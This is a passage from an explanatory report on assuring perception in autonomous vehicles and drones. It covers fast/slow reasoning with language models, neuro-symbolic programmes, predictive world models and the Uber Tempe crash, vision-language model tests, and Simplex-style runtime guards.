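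When the slow process runs, its answer replaces the fast one. The slow answer must be right whenever the fast one was right, but if the fast answer was wrong, the slow one may be right or wrong. Salay and Czarnecki assume that a correct label never leads to a more dangerous action than an incorrect one, so the slow answer is always at least as safe. The requirement is demanding because it applies to each object separately. A slow process that is more accurate on average could still violate it many times a day.

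### Assuring each part

Developers would test the normaliser the most. Every classifier can use the same one, which justifies the effort, and developers may be able to prove that it handles simple changes such as rotation or added noise. It needs to work only in conditions that people can tolerate, for example up to a certain density of fog. Salay and Czarnecki expect the test results to stay valid as the world changes, because the notion of an object is so basic. This seems optimistic. A normaliser might give a deer something like wheels, and the classifier would then never receive the evidence that the object was unfamiliar.

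For the fast classifier, they favour networks that people can inspect. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with fragments of training pictures, and a bird expert can check whether those fragments distinguish the species. The comparison itself is harder to check. Evidence is mixed on whether networks judge similarity as people do, particularly when the judgement depends on knowledge about the objects.

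The slow process would draw on a knowledge base written in concepts that people understand. Engineers could read it and use formal methods to search it for contradictions and gaps. The slow process's conclusions could also serve as labels for testing the fast classifier. Developers would compare the whole system's decisions with people's, image by image.

Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge one large gap in handling unfamiliar objects that require an immediate response. The fast classifier may not recognize that the object is unfamiliar, and slow reasoning has no time to run. Even when there is enough time, they only hypothesize that slow reasoning can refute the fast answer accurately enough, and this still has to be tested.

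### Language models in the slow role

Salay and Czarnecki proposed building the slow process from symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules. Their candidates included formal theories of common sense and logics that allow exceptions. Several later systems instead use large language models or vision-language models. These models contain a great deal of general knowledge that nobody has to write down as rules.

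Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built an early example called AESOP. Five of the six work at Stanford and two at the chipmaker Nvidia, one of them at both. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text description. A small language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In its simplest version, the fast process compares the new list with stored lists from earlier, uneventful operation:

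anomaly score = −(highest cosine similarity to any stored list)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. If the score is higher than 95% of the scores for ordinary observations, the system sends the description to a large language model. That model chooses between carrying on and one of several prepared escapes, such as landing in a field.

The drone is still flying while it waits for the language model's answer, so its planner computes a path to each escape area and makes all the paths identical for the first stretch, which covers the time allowed for reasoning. In practice, the drone usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues proved that it will reach the chosen area within a fixed time if an escape was reachable at the start and the answer arrives within the allowed time. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the area the language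 model had chosen. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of cases, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger did so in 15%.

These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on text descriptions of unusual situations facing an air taxi, GPT-4 decided correctly 90% of the time when it reasoned step by step. But it took 18.9 seconds on average, while the simulation had allowed 1.5. For flights with a real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds and was right 77% of the time in the air-taxi test.

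### Reasoning before the emergency

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, shortened the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. While a drone flies normally, their system, FORTRESS, uses a vision-language model to mark possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. It also uses a language model to list what could go wrong in these surroundings, in short phrases such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and stores an embedding of each phrase.

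When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS checks descriptions of nearby places against these phrases. The distance between two descriptions is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For each danger, the system has already found a threshold distance that nearly all known safe descriptions exceed. If 95% of them lie at least 0.6 from "Worker Injury", for example, a description at a distance of 0.5 counts as dangerous. A planner then looks for a path that avoids the dangerous areas and ends at a stored landing place. On a walking robot, this check could accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one, although the training data contained no such accident.

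The table gives the average delays from both studies and the distance a car would cover in that time at 50 km/h.

| Task | System | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene and compare it with past experience | AESOP | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Choose a response with GPT-3.5 Turbo | AESOP | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| Choose a response with GPT-4 | AESOP | 18.9 s | 262 m |
| Find landing places (in advance) | FORTRESS | 5.8 s | 81 m |
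| List dangers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in advance) | FORTRESS | 15.7 s | 217 m |
| Check a place against the listed dangers | FORTRESS | 0.01 s | 0.2 m |
| Plan an escape path | FORTRESS | 1.3 s | 18 m |

The language models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may be faster, more accurate or both. But Waymo's remote staff already serve as a slow process for its fleet, and the few seconds they need are part of what makes freeways difficult.

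Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous descriptions the system flags and the share of safe ones it accepts. The best embedding models scored 97% for a boat, 90% for a road vehicle and 90% for the walking robot. The reasoning model o4-mini, asked about each description on the spot, scored 76%, 86% and 85%. But a different embedding model was best in each case. The best model for the boat scored only 73% for the robot, and the best model for the robot scored 72% for the boat. A developer who had to choose one embedding model before entering a new environment therefore could not count on 90%.

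FORTRESS partly closes the gap that Salay and Czarnecki admit. It takes about a hundredth of a second to apply a prepared judgement to something it has never encountered. This relies on the idea that dangers vary endlessly in their details but belong to a limited number of general kinds. The system still needs a monitor to raise the alarm, which Ganai and colleagues assume the robot already has. It also handles only stationary refuges, but a car on a freeway may have to merge into moving traffic to reach safety.

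The original design uses the slow process to determine whether the woman is a cyclist. AESOP and FORTRESS instead use it to determine whether the situation is dangerous and where to go. That is probably more useful for a novel object, because no label on the list is correct.

### What became of symbolic reasoning

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for a large test of the symbolic alternative. Its programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), combines neural networks with explicit rules and facts. *ANSR* starts from the complaint that engineers can now find many defects in trained networks but can repair them only by retraining, which may not remove them. DARPA's hypothesis is that background knowledge and symbolic reasoning will help systems generalise to new situations and provide evidence for assurance.

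Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists a budget of $19 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $4 million for 2026, and infers that the programme is probably near completion. Susmit Jha, whose argument about curve fitting helped to start this debate, leads one of the teams. He belongs to the symbolic camp, but according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, his project combines logic programming with foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots.

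*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from another ANSR project. A simulated drone had five minutes to find particular cars, given descriptions such as "red SUV", in a neighbourhood 500 metres across. Neural networks detected the cars and their colours. A symbolic world model then combined sightings over time and discarded impossible ones, such as a car high in the air or inside a wall. The full system found 61.8% of its targets, compared with 29.6% for a baseline with a standard detector and planner.

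The world model's share of this gain depended on the planner. Adding the world model raised the success rate from 40.3% to 61.8% with the team's own planner, but made almost no difference with the baseline's planner (36.2% and 36.3%). The experiment shows that simple physical rules can remove perception errors. But it hardly tests an open world, because the drone started with an accurate map of every wall, tree and road and looked for only two types of car in eight colours. It also measured success in finding cars, not safety.

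Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, also take a symbolic approach. They propose that perception should produce a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them. The relation "person riding bicycle" is closer to the concept of a cyclist than a box around a familiar shape is. They would use foundation models to extract knowledge offline and faster, specialised programs on the road. Speed is a problem for symbolic methods too. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, observe that even the best logic solvers run on ordinary processors, which slows the neural networks they work with, and propose a solver that runs on graphics chips.

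Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) test reasoning about conflicting labels more directly in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*. They trained six detectors, five for different kinds of bad weather or airborne debris and one for clear conditions, and tested them on aerial images with unfamiliar mixtures of these conditions. For each detector, the system learns rules that flag a label as suspect when the object's features lie in the wrong place relative to typical training examples. It then decides which detectors to trust for which classes, to label as many objects as possible while keeping contradictions, such as one object labeled both a vehicle and a pedestrian, below a set limit.

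On ordinary test images, this did no better than letting the detectors vote. It did better when an attacker made some detectors agree on wrong labels. With 90% of the targeted labels flipped, the system scored 0.42 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, against 0.35 for voting. However, the researchers had first removed every detection that matched no real object, which a car could not do. Reasoning about consistency seems to help most when errors are coordinated, as they would also be if several detectors shared a fault.

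### Errors that never reach the slow process

A classifier that is wrong but confident passes the "good enough" test, so the slow process never starts. Salay and Czarnecki recognise this. In their example, a picture resembles a cyclist so closely that the system would catch the error only if it had a separate class called "BicycleRide". Adding classes this way means going back to fixing failures one at a time.

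Suppose a fast classifier labels 10,000 objects and gets 200 wrong. It has low confidence in 80 of the wrong answers and in 400 of the right ones, so 480 objects go to the slow process. If that process is right 90% of the time, as GPT-4 was in the air-taxi test, it corrects 72 errors but also changes 40 right answers to wrong ones. The number of errors falls only from 200 to 168. Even a perfect slow process would leave the 120 errors that the classifier made with confidence.

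Running the slow process on every object would need no trigger but could add more errors than it fixes. If it were right 90% of the time on ordinary objects too, it would correct 180 errors and spoil 980 right answers. Its accuracy on easy objects would presumably be higher, but it would have to exceed 98% to match the fast classifier.

A better trigger can compare the scene with past experience, as AESOP's does, instead of relying on the classifier's confidence. Sinha and colleagues tested this fast check on simulated driving scenes inspired by real failures, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. It caught 69% of these anomalies with a small language model and 95% with a larger one, while flagging 5% of ordinary scenes. Two older OOD methods caught 40%. The language models were given correct lists of the objects present, so the results with a real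 detector would probably be worse.

The system misses a danger if either stage misses it. GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous situations in the air-taxi test. If it did equally well on the driving scenes that reached it, the two stages together would catch about 61% of the dangers with the small model and 85% with the larger one.

### Reasoning from the same images

A slow check adds less information if it relies on the same evidence as the fast classifier. In the flower example, a positive result from the wheel classifier was informative because it rarely misclassified pedestrians as being on wheels. If round clusters of flowers caused it to give a positive result for 40% of pedestrians, that result would raise the odds of a cyclist to only 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. The slow process tests for narrower properties than the cyclist classifier does, so the two need not make the same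 errors, but developers would have to measure how often they do.

AESOP has a more obvious version of the problem, because its language model reads a description and never receives the image. If the detector reports a deer as a bicycle, the language model has to reason about a bicycle. In the simulator, the detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs as images of stop signs, and the system needs to tell the two apart.

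A vision-language model receives the picture itself, but may hardly use it. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models on DriveBench, a collection of driving questions, then asked again with black images in place of the pictures. On multiple-choice questions about perception, mostly about how an object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the pictures and 59.5% without them. People scored 93.3% with the pictures, and guessing would give about 33%.

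The models could guess from what usually happens in traffic and from the questions, which included the camera that had captured the object and the object's position in the frame. Their written explanations sounded equally plausible in both conditions. When the question mentioned that the image was damaged, several models began to answer that they could not tell, so they had some ability to detect the problem but seldom used it unprompted.

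The largest model tested in DriveBench, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without the pictures, so the results don't show that all vision-language models ignore images. Motion is also hard to judge from a single frame, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise a deer. But the results do undermine a common way of checking these systems, because a model can score well and give a sensible explanation without any visual evidence.

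Similar problems persist in small models that anyone can download. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about driving. When they added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene, the models changed their answers in 29% of cases on average. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because some answers should stay the same in any weather. The results for negated questions are clearer. Five of the six models scored between 37% and 52% on negated weather questions, where guessing would give 50%.

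This matters for a slow process that relies on yes-or-no questions. One model, Moondream, was right on 85% of the junction questions whose answer was yes but only 46% of those whose answer was no. If Moondream were asked whether the flower-covered object had wheels, a yes would be weak evidence of wheels.

The same experiment offers some support for the original division of labour. At junctions, all six models answered at least 78% of simple perception questions correctly, but their accuracy on hazard questions ranged from 34% to 81%. A system could therefore use a network only to identify what is visible and leave the inference to explicit rules, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed. Stronger models released since then may not need the rules. Developers could check by repeating the black-image and negation tests on the model they intend to use.

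### Can anyone inspect the slow process?

One argument for symbolic reasoning was that engineers could read it. A vision-language model can write out its reasons, but the text doesn't necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked models for evidence, the models often supported wrong answers with general safety advice or invented details, such as a wet road that was not in the picture. An investigator who relied on such an explanation after a crash could repair the wrong thing.

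Symbolic reasoning is also only partly open to inspection. Engineers can read the rule that a cyclist needs wheels, but a neural network still decides whether wheels are present. They can trace a wrong conclusion to a particular rule or network answer, which makes faults much easier to diagnose. This gives no upper bound on how often the networks will give wrong answers.

AESOP and FORTRESS recover some of this transparency by limiting what the opaque model can do. AESOP's language model can only choose to carry on or to take an escape that engineers have prepared, and the planner keeps at least one of these escapes reachable. In FORTRESS, engineers can read the list of dangers before a trip, add any that are missing, and later look up which danger ruled out each landing place. They can check the list without understanding how the language model produced it.

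These limits work best against a reckless response. They don't protect against wrongly carrying on, which GPT-4 did in 11% of the dangerous air-taxi situations. Developers would have to bound that error by testing, as they would for the fast classifier. They would have far fewer cases to test, because the slow reasoning runs only in unusual situations.

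## Can perception work by predicting what the sensors will report?

Slow reasoning helps only if it starts at the right moment, and a classifier's confidence score is a poor trigger. Jha and colleagues propose using prediction error instead, in a design they call model-centered assurance. The prediction error is the difference between what the world model predicts a sensor will report next and the actual reading. If the error is small, the system slightly corrects the model. If it is large, the system registers a surprise, which means that a sensor has misread something, the model is wrong, or the world has changed unexpectedly.

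Prediction starts with the objects and works out what sensor readings they should cause, whereas ordinary perception infers the objects from an image. Prediction also guides where the sensor software searches. If the model contains the position of the lane markings a moment ago, the lane detector can search in the right place and keep track of the lane where the paint has worn off.

The idea resembles predictive processing, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes only the errors on to higher levels (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, 2021). Jha and colleagues welcome the resemblance but justify their design on engineering grounds.

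### Tracking one car

Suppose the car ahead was 50 metres away at the last reading and is pulling away at 5 metres per second. The model predicts that 0.2 seconds later it will be 51 metres away. The driver may have braked or accelerated in the meantime, so the prediction has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1 metre. The radar then reports 52 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, combines the two figures:

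gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × P

P is the variance of the prediction, here 1² = 1, and R is the variance of the measurement, here 0.5² = 0.25. The gain is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the new estimate is 51.8 metres. Its variance is 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres, smaller than either source's alone. If the standard deviations had been swapped, making the prediction more reliable than the measurement, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only to 51.2 metres.

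These formulas don't detect surprises by themselves. If the radar had reported 43 metres, the filter would have moved its estimate of the car's distance to 44.6 metres without flagging the reading. To detect a surprise, the system compares the error with its expected size, √(P + R), which is about 1.1 metres here. An error of 1 metre is normal. The 43-metre reading would give an error of 8 metres, about seven times the expected size, so either the radar has picked up a reflection or something has appeared between the radar and the car.

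The threshold matters, as it does for an OOD detector. If errors follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them exceed three standard deviations by chance. A system that tracks 30 objects ten times a second makes 300 comparisons a second, so it would get a false surprise roughly every 1.2 seconds. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row on the same object would reduce that to about one every eight minutes, and requiring three in a row would reduce it to about one every two days. Jha and colleagues likewise treat a surprise as genuine only when it lasts for more than a few frames or affects several sensors.

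They want to use this method to estimate objects' types and intentions as well as their positions. The model could hold two candidate descriptions of an object, one as a bicycle and one as a pedestrian, and favour the one with the smaller prediction error. Exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute for such rich models, so the software would adjust an approximate model step by step until the error is as small as possible.

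### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
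| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with its label. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because she was not near a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers.

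The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms that might cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph. The safety operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

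A predictive design would have kept the woman's position and sideways speed in its model however it labelled her. The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that she walked about nine metres across the road in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. A cyclist riding along the lane would have barely moved sideways. If the lidar's position error had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, one second of her movement would have favoured "crossing the road" over "riding along it" by e^(1.6² / (2 × 0.5²)), or about 170 to 1.

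The car had enough time to use this information. At 45 mph, and within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop. It could have stopped in time by starting to brake a little over two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her.

Jha and colleagues cite the crash as evidence for their design, but Uber fixed this fault without adopting it. The company changed the software to use an object's earlier positions even when its label changes. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a new version from September 2018, the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history helped. The crash is strong evidence that a car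 needs a world model with a memory, but much weaker evidence that the model must also predict sensor readings.

### Responding to a surprise

The system can respond to a surprise by adjusting its sensors, its model or the world. If a single sensor's readings don't match the model's predictions, the most likely cause is a brief misreading, so the system ignores that sensor for a few frames and relies on the others. If a whole class of sensors is impaired for longer, the system may need to get the missing information another way. In fog, for example, cameras may lose the lane markings, but radar can still track nearby cars, and their movements show where the lanes are.

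If the readings from many sensors don't match the model, the world has probably not developed as predicted, and the system changes the model. In the worst case, it discards the model and rebuilds it from several frames of ordinary, backwards perception. The system can also adjust the world, usually by moving the car. For example, when low sun dazzles the cameras, the car might change lanes to drive in the shade of a truck.

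A second level of software chooses among these responses by reasoning about causes. Suppose a camera has tracked a van on a freeway for some time and then, from closer up, reports a bicycle because one is painted on the back of the van. The second level can combine the earlier label with the rule that bicycles may not use the freeway, and conclude that the object is still a van. Bloomfield and Rushby describe another case, based on a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan, in which a vehicle that the system has tracked for some time suddenly disappears. The second level infers that an undetected object, such as a white truck against white clouds, is blocking the view. It adds this object to the model, which makes the detectors more sensitive to it, and the car can change lanes as a precaution.

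The second level also tries to prevent surprises. If a parked truck could be hiding a car, the second level adds a "ghost", an object with a low probability, and the planner avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the ghost were real. When the view clears, sensor data confirms the ghost or rules it out, and neither result is a surprise. A similar rule might have helped the Waymo car that lost sight of the officer directing traffic.

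Jha and colleagues argue that faults in the second level can't make the model less safe, because its additions only reduce the number of actions that count as safe. This is true of ghosts, but in the case of the painted bicycle, the second level removes a possible cyclist from the model. If someone really were cycling on the freeway, the same rule would remove a correct detection. Uber's software had a comparable fault because it was built on the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. Knowledge of what normally happens can correct a classifier's error, but it can also suppress a correct warning about a rare event.

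### The safety argument

The world model doesn't need to be exact. It needs to be "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe on the road. A model that makes a pedestrian half a metre too wide meets this condition, while one that makes her too narrow may not. Conventional software can then check the car's plans against the model. The argument for the model itself has three steps:

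1. As long as prediction errors are small, the model is safely approximate.
2. When an error is large, the system's response keeps the model safely approximate or makes it so again.
3. Surprises occur whenever they should. Developers could test this by deliberately corrupting sensor interpretations in a simulator.

The main threat to the first step is a systemic fault in the detectors. Suppose they never report red cars. The world model then contains no red cars and predicts none, which matches what the detectors report. The prediction error stays at zero until the vehicle hits a red car. The same thing happens if the detectors place every object ten feet too far to the left or consistently classify stop signs as something else.

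Using different kinds of sensors offers some protection, because a fault goes unnoticed only if it affects every sensor that could reveal it. A lidar may detect what a camera network misses, as with the flowery bicycle. Jha and colleagues assume that different kinds of sensors fail independently. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one object in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million. But if just 1% of the objects the camera misses are also invisible to the lidar, the rate is one in a million, 100 times as high. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no feasible test can validate independence, though developers can gain modest confidence in it.

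A novel object can also fail to cause a surprise. Jha and colleagues would rather predict a list of detected objects than individual pixels, because many details of an image, such as exact colours, have no bearing on safety. But if the detectors miss a deer standing in an empty lane, their report matches the model's prediction of an empty lane, even though the deer has changed the pixels. If the detectors instead report the deer as a cyclist, the car still gets no warning while the deer stands still. When the deer bolts across the road, it leaves the path predicted for a cyclist, and the error grows within a few frames.

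### Can simulation find systemic faults?

Jha and colleagues want to find systemic faults before the car goes on the road. A simulator creates a street and renders what the car's sensors would record. The perception software builds a model of the street from this data, and a program compares that model with the simulated street. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles, some in rain or fog, could reasonably establish that no systemic faults remain. This is far less than the distance needed to demonstrate safety by test driving, because the simulation doesn't have to find every rare failure.

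This is convincing for broad faults. If the system fails on red cars and one simulated car in ten is red, the tests will reveal the fault almost at once. Even a fault that affects one object in a million has a 95% chance of showing up among three million randomly generated objects. Unlike real roads, the simulator also supplies the correct answer for every frame.

But the simulator can generate only objects that somebody has modelled. If nobody modelled deer, the test can't reveal that the detectors miss them. A network may also respond differently to a rendered object than to a real one, so it could pass in simulation and fail on the road.

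The argument's two kinds of perception error also leave out a third. Simulation should find systemic faults, and the system can wait for local faults to pass because they last only a few frames. But the flower-covered bicycle is too unusual for the simulator to include, and the error it causes persists from frame to frame. If such narrow, lasting faults are numerous, as the heavy-tail argument suggests, neither simulation nor waiting deals with them.

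Rushby has become more cautious about this approach. In 2025, he and Bloomfield wrote that a predictive design with a second level of reasoning can justify modest confidence. On their rough scale, that means about one failure in a million, whereas systems whose failure could be fatal require about one in a billion. They now propose using the design only to make emergencies rare enough that a simple backup system seldom has to intervene.

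### The later experiments

Roy, Cobb and colleagues, including Jha, ran the first substantial test of these ideas in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022). They built a two-layer monitor that measures how surprising a network's answer is.

The first layer computes the Mahalanobis distance described earlier twice, once to compare the image's features with those of training images of the same class, and once to compare how much each feature contributed to the answer. If either distance exceeds 95% of those in the training data, the monitor flags the image. Roy and colleagues tested this layer on networks trained on small photographs of everyday objects or of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it rejected between 84% and 98% of unfamiliar ones. It rejected more unfamiliar images than each of three older methods in three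 of the five tests, but at least one of those methods had a higher AUROC in every test.

The second layer uses the rest of the scene to predict what an object should be. It represents the objects as a network of points, hides the label of one, and calculates how likely that label is given the labels, positions and sizes of its neighbours. To test it, Roy and colleagues made 106,060 pictures in which a familiar object, such as an elephant, appears in a surprising place. The full layer reached an AUROC of 98.0%, while a version that ignored the neighbours' labels reached 58.9%.

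The test behind this result may have been easier than it looks. Ordinary softmax confidence scored 4.3% on it, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence therefore ranked the pictures almost perfectly in the wrong order, and reversing that ranking would have scored 95.7%. Something about the misplaced objects apparently made the network more confident, perhaps the way the researchers inserted them.

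When the second layer used the neighbours' labels, its accuracy rose from 77% to 98% on normally placed objects but fell from 69% to 30% on misplaced ones. Roy and colleagues regard the fall as consistent with the surprise that the monitor measures. Expectations from context improve perception of ordinary scenes but worsen it for rare ones, such as a pedestrian on a freeway, so a car's perception system must not use the context-based label when the surprise is large.

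Neither layer predicted a sensor's next reading, because the tests used single pictures. The second layer also dealt with familiar objects. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) gives the example of a live fish in a desert, which is surprising to someone who knows fish but is not a novel object. A familiar object that surprises and a novel object both conflict with what the observer expected, and only a search of memory distinguishes them. Ciria and colleagues reviewed robots based on predictive processing and found too little work on combining several external senses and on weighting errors by reliability, both of which a car would need.

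Jha's group later developed Trinity, a three-layer system described in *Lightning Talk* (Jha, 2023). The upper layers use more context and predict what the lower ones should find, and the mismatch gives a numerical measure of surprise. *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* (Jha, 2025) reports that a newer method based on large pretrained models scored 90.8 and 87.3 on two collections of out-of-context objects, without special training. The group's earlier graph network scored 73.3 and 84.9, and a vision-language model used alone scored 23.5 and 26.8.

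Jha also lists failures in reasoning about quantities, space and time. Since 2024 the group has been moving from fixed layers to a committee of models that exchange conclusions. The system would check whether these conclusions are consistent within and between layers. This design still compares independent descriptions of the scene but relies less on predicting sensor readings.

### Generating an example of each class

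Trinity's lowest layer uses generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns to separate the classes from one another. A generative classifier learns what members of each class look like, and asks how probable the image would be if the object belonged to that class. It chooses the class with the highest value of:

ln(probability of the image, given the class) + ln(probability of the class)

In a simple version, the software generates the cyclist, pedestrian and car that best match the image, then measures the mismatch between each one and the image. Suppose real cyclists usually score below 12 as cyclists, and a deer scores 31 as a cyclist, 40 as a pedestrian and 58 as a car. Softmax would convert the deer's scores into a confident "cyclist", even though the raw mismatches show that it fits none of the classes.

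Jha compares Trinity with ResNet, a widely used classifier, on six classes of road object, with part of each object covered.

| Share of the object covered | ResNet, all objects | Trinity, all objects | ResNet, bicycles | Trinity, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 95.5% | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 93.1% | 2.4% | 31.4% |

When half of each object is covered, ResNet's overall accuracy falls by less than ten points, but the network recognises almost no bicycles. Bicycles make up only about 1% of the objects, so missing them barely affects overall accuracy. Trinity does much better, though it still misses two-thirds of the half-covered bicycles.

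The experiment tested familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, so it gives no direct evidence about unfamiliar objects such as deer. The failure of reconstruction error in Li and colleagues' tests is a reason for doubt. A generative classifier recognises a deer as new only if its model of a cyclist is too limited to fit a deer as well.

### Reconstructing the scene

Inverse graphics applies the same principle to the whole scene. The software guesses the shape, position and lighting of each object, renders the image this scene would produce, and compares it with the camera image. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

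This approach could describe a novel object without naming it. A car that has reconstructed a solid shape one metre high and two metres long, 40 metres ahead, has most of the information it needs to avoid a deer. However, if the software can build only people, bicycles and cars, it will choose the closest of these, much as a softmax classifier does. In a single image, a small object nearby can also look the same as a large one far away, so the software needs a second viewpoint or a lidar to tell them apart.

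The search can also be slow, though prediction helps. If each attempt takes 5 milliseconds and a search from nothing takes 100 attempts, the search lasts half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. If the world model supplies a good first guess from the previous frame, five attempts may be enough. The search is slowest for a novel object that has just appeared, because the object was not in the previous frame, and this is when speed matters most.

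### Surprise in video

Video models come closest to the original proposal because they predict over time. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts abstract features rather than pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce every leaf and shadow.

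The researchers borrowed a method that psychologists use with infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. They showed the network pairs of videos, one physically possible and the other impossible, for example one in which an object vanishes while behind a screen. The network passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It passed on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys collection, but on only 62% of those in a harder collection, InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, performed closer to chance.

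V-JEPA's training included neither object labels nor an explicit rule that objects continue to exist when out of sight. This supports the claim that prediction error can show that something is wrong without a list of classes. It also suggests a middle option between predicting pixels, which change for many harmless reasons, and predicting a list of objects, which may leave out the deer.

A car has a harder task than choosing between two matched videos. It receives only one, and has to decide whether the prediction error is large enough to act on. A deer on the road also breaks no law of physics, so a video model would have to make a large prediction error because deer are rare there. That error would have to stand out from those caused by rain, reflections and ordinary drivers who change their minds.

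## Can a simple guard protect a system whose perception cannot be verified?

Slow reasoning and prediction both aim to make the world model more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that it will still sometimes be wrong, and look for designs in which safety depends on it as little as possible. They would surround the neural networks with guards, which are separate, simpler programs that check a system while it runs and override it when it violates a safety condition. If engineers can show by conventional means that the guards work, they don't need to understand the networks.

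The alternative is to make the networks themselves trustworthy. Developers write down requirements and hazards, collect training data that cover all of them, and train the networks with well-regarded tools. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but don't think it provides assurance. Methods that guarantee a network's robustness work only for fairly simple networks, not for a car's object detector. Training sets are also so large that another AI system often labels them, which makes their quality doubtful.

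Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They want governments to encourage or require external monitoring in high-risk applications. But they see a spectrum between the two approaches, and would accept a guard that uses some learning if a simpler guard stands behind it.

### Guarding a drone and guarding a car

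Most guards follow a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the design is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify the controller.

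A simple guard works well for a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a defined block of airspace. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the guard takes half a second to react and the position could be wrong by 5 metres, the guard must take control at least 55 metres from the boundary. The position comes from a conventional navigation system and the stopping distance follows from basic physics, so engineers can assure the guard regardless of what the learned software does.

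A car has to avoid people and other vehicles, whose positions aren't on any map. Its guard must therefore detect them, the same task that made neural networks necessary.

A guard without learning could work like the automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against vehicles coming from the side at intersections. A crude guard can also cause harm. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a lane-keeping guard steers it back towards the cyclist.

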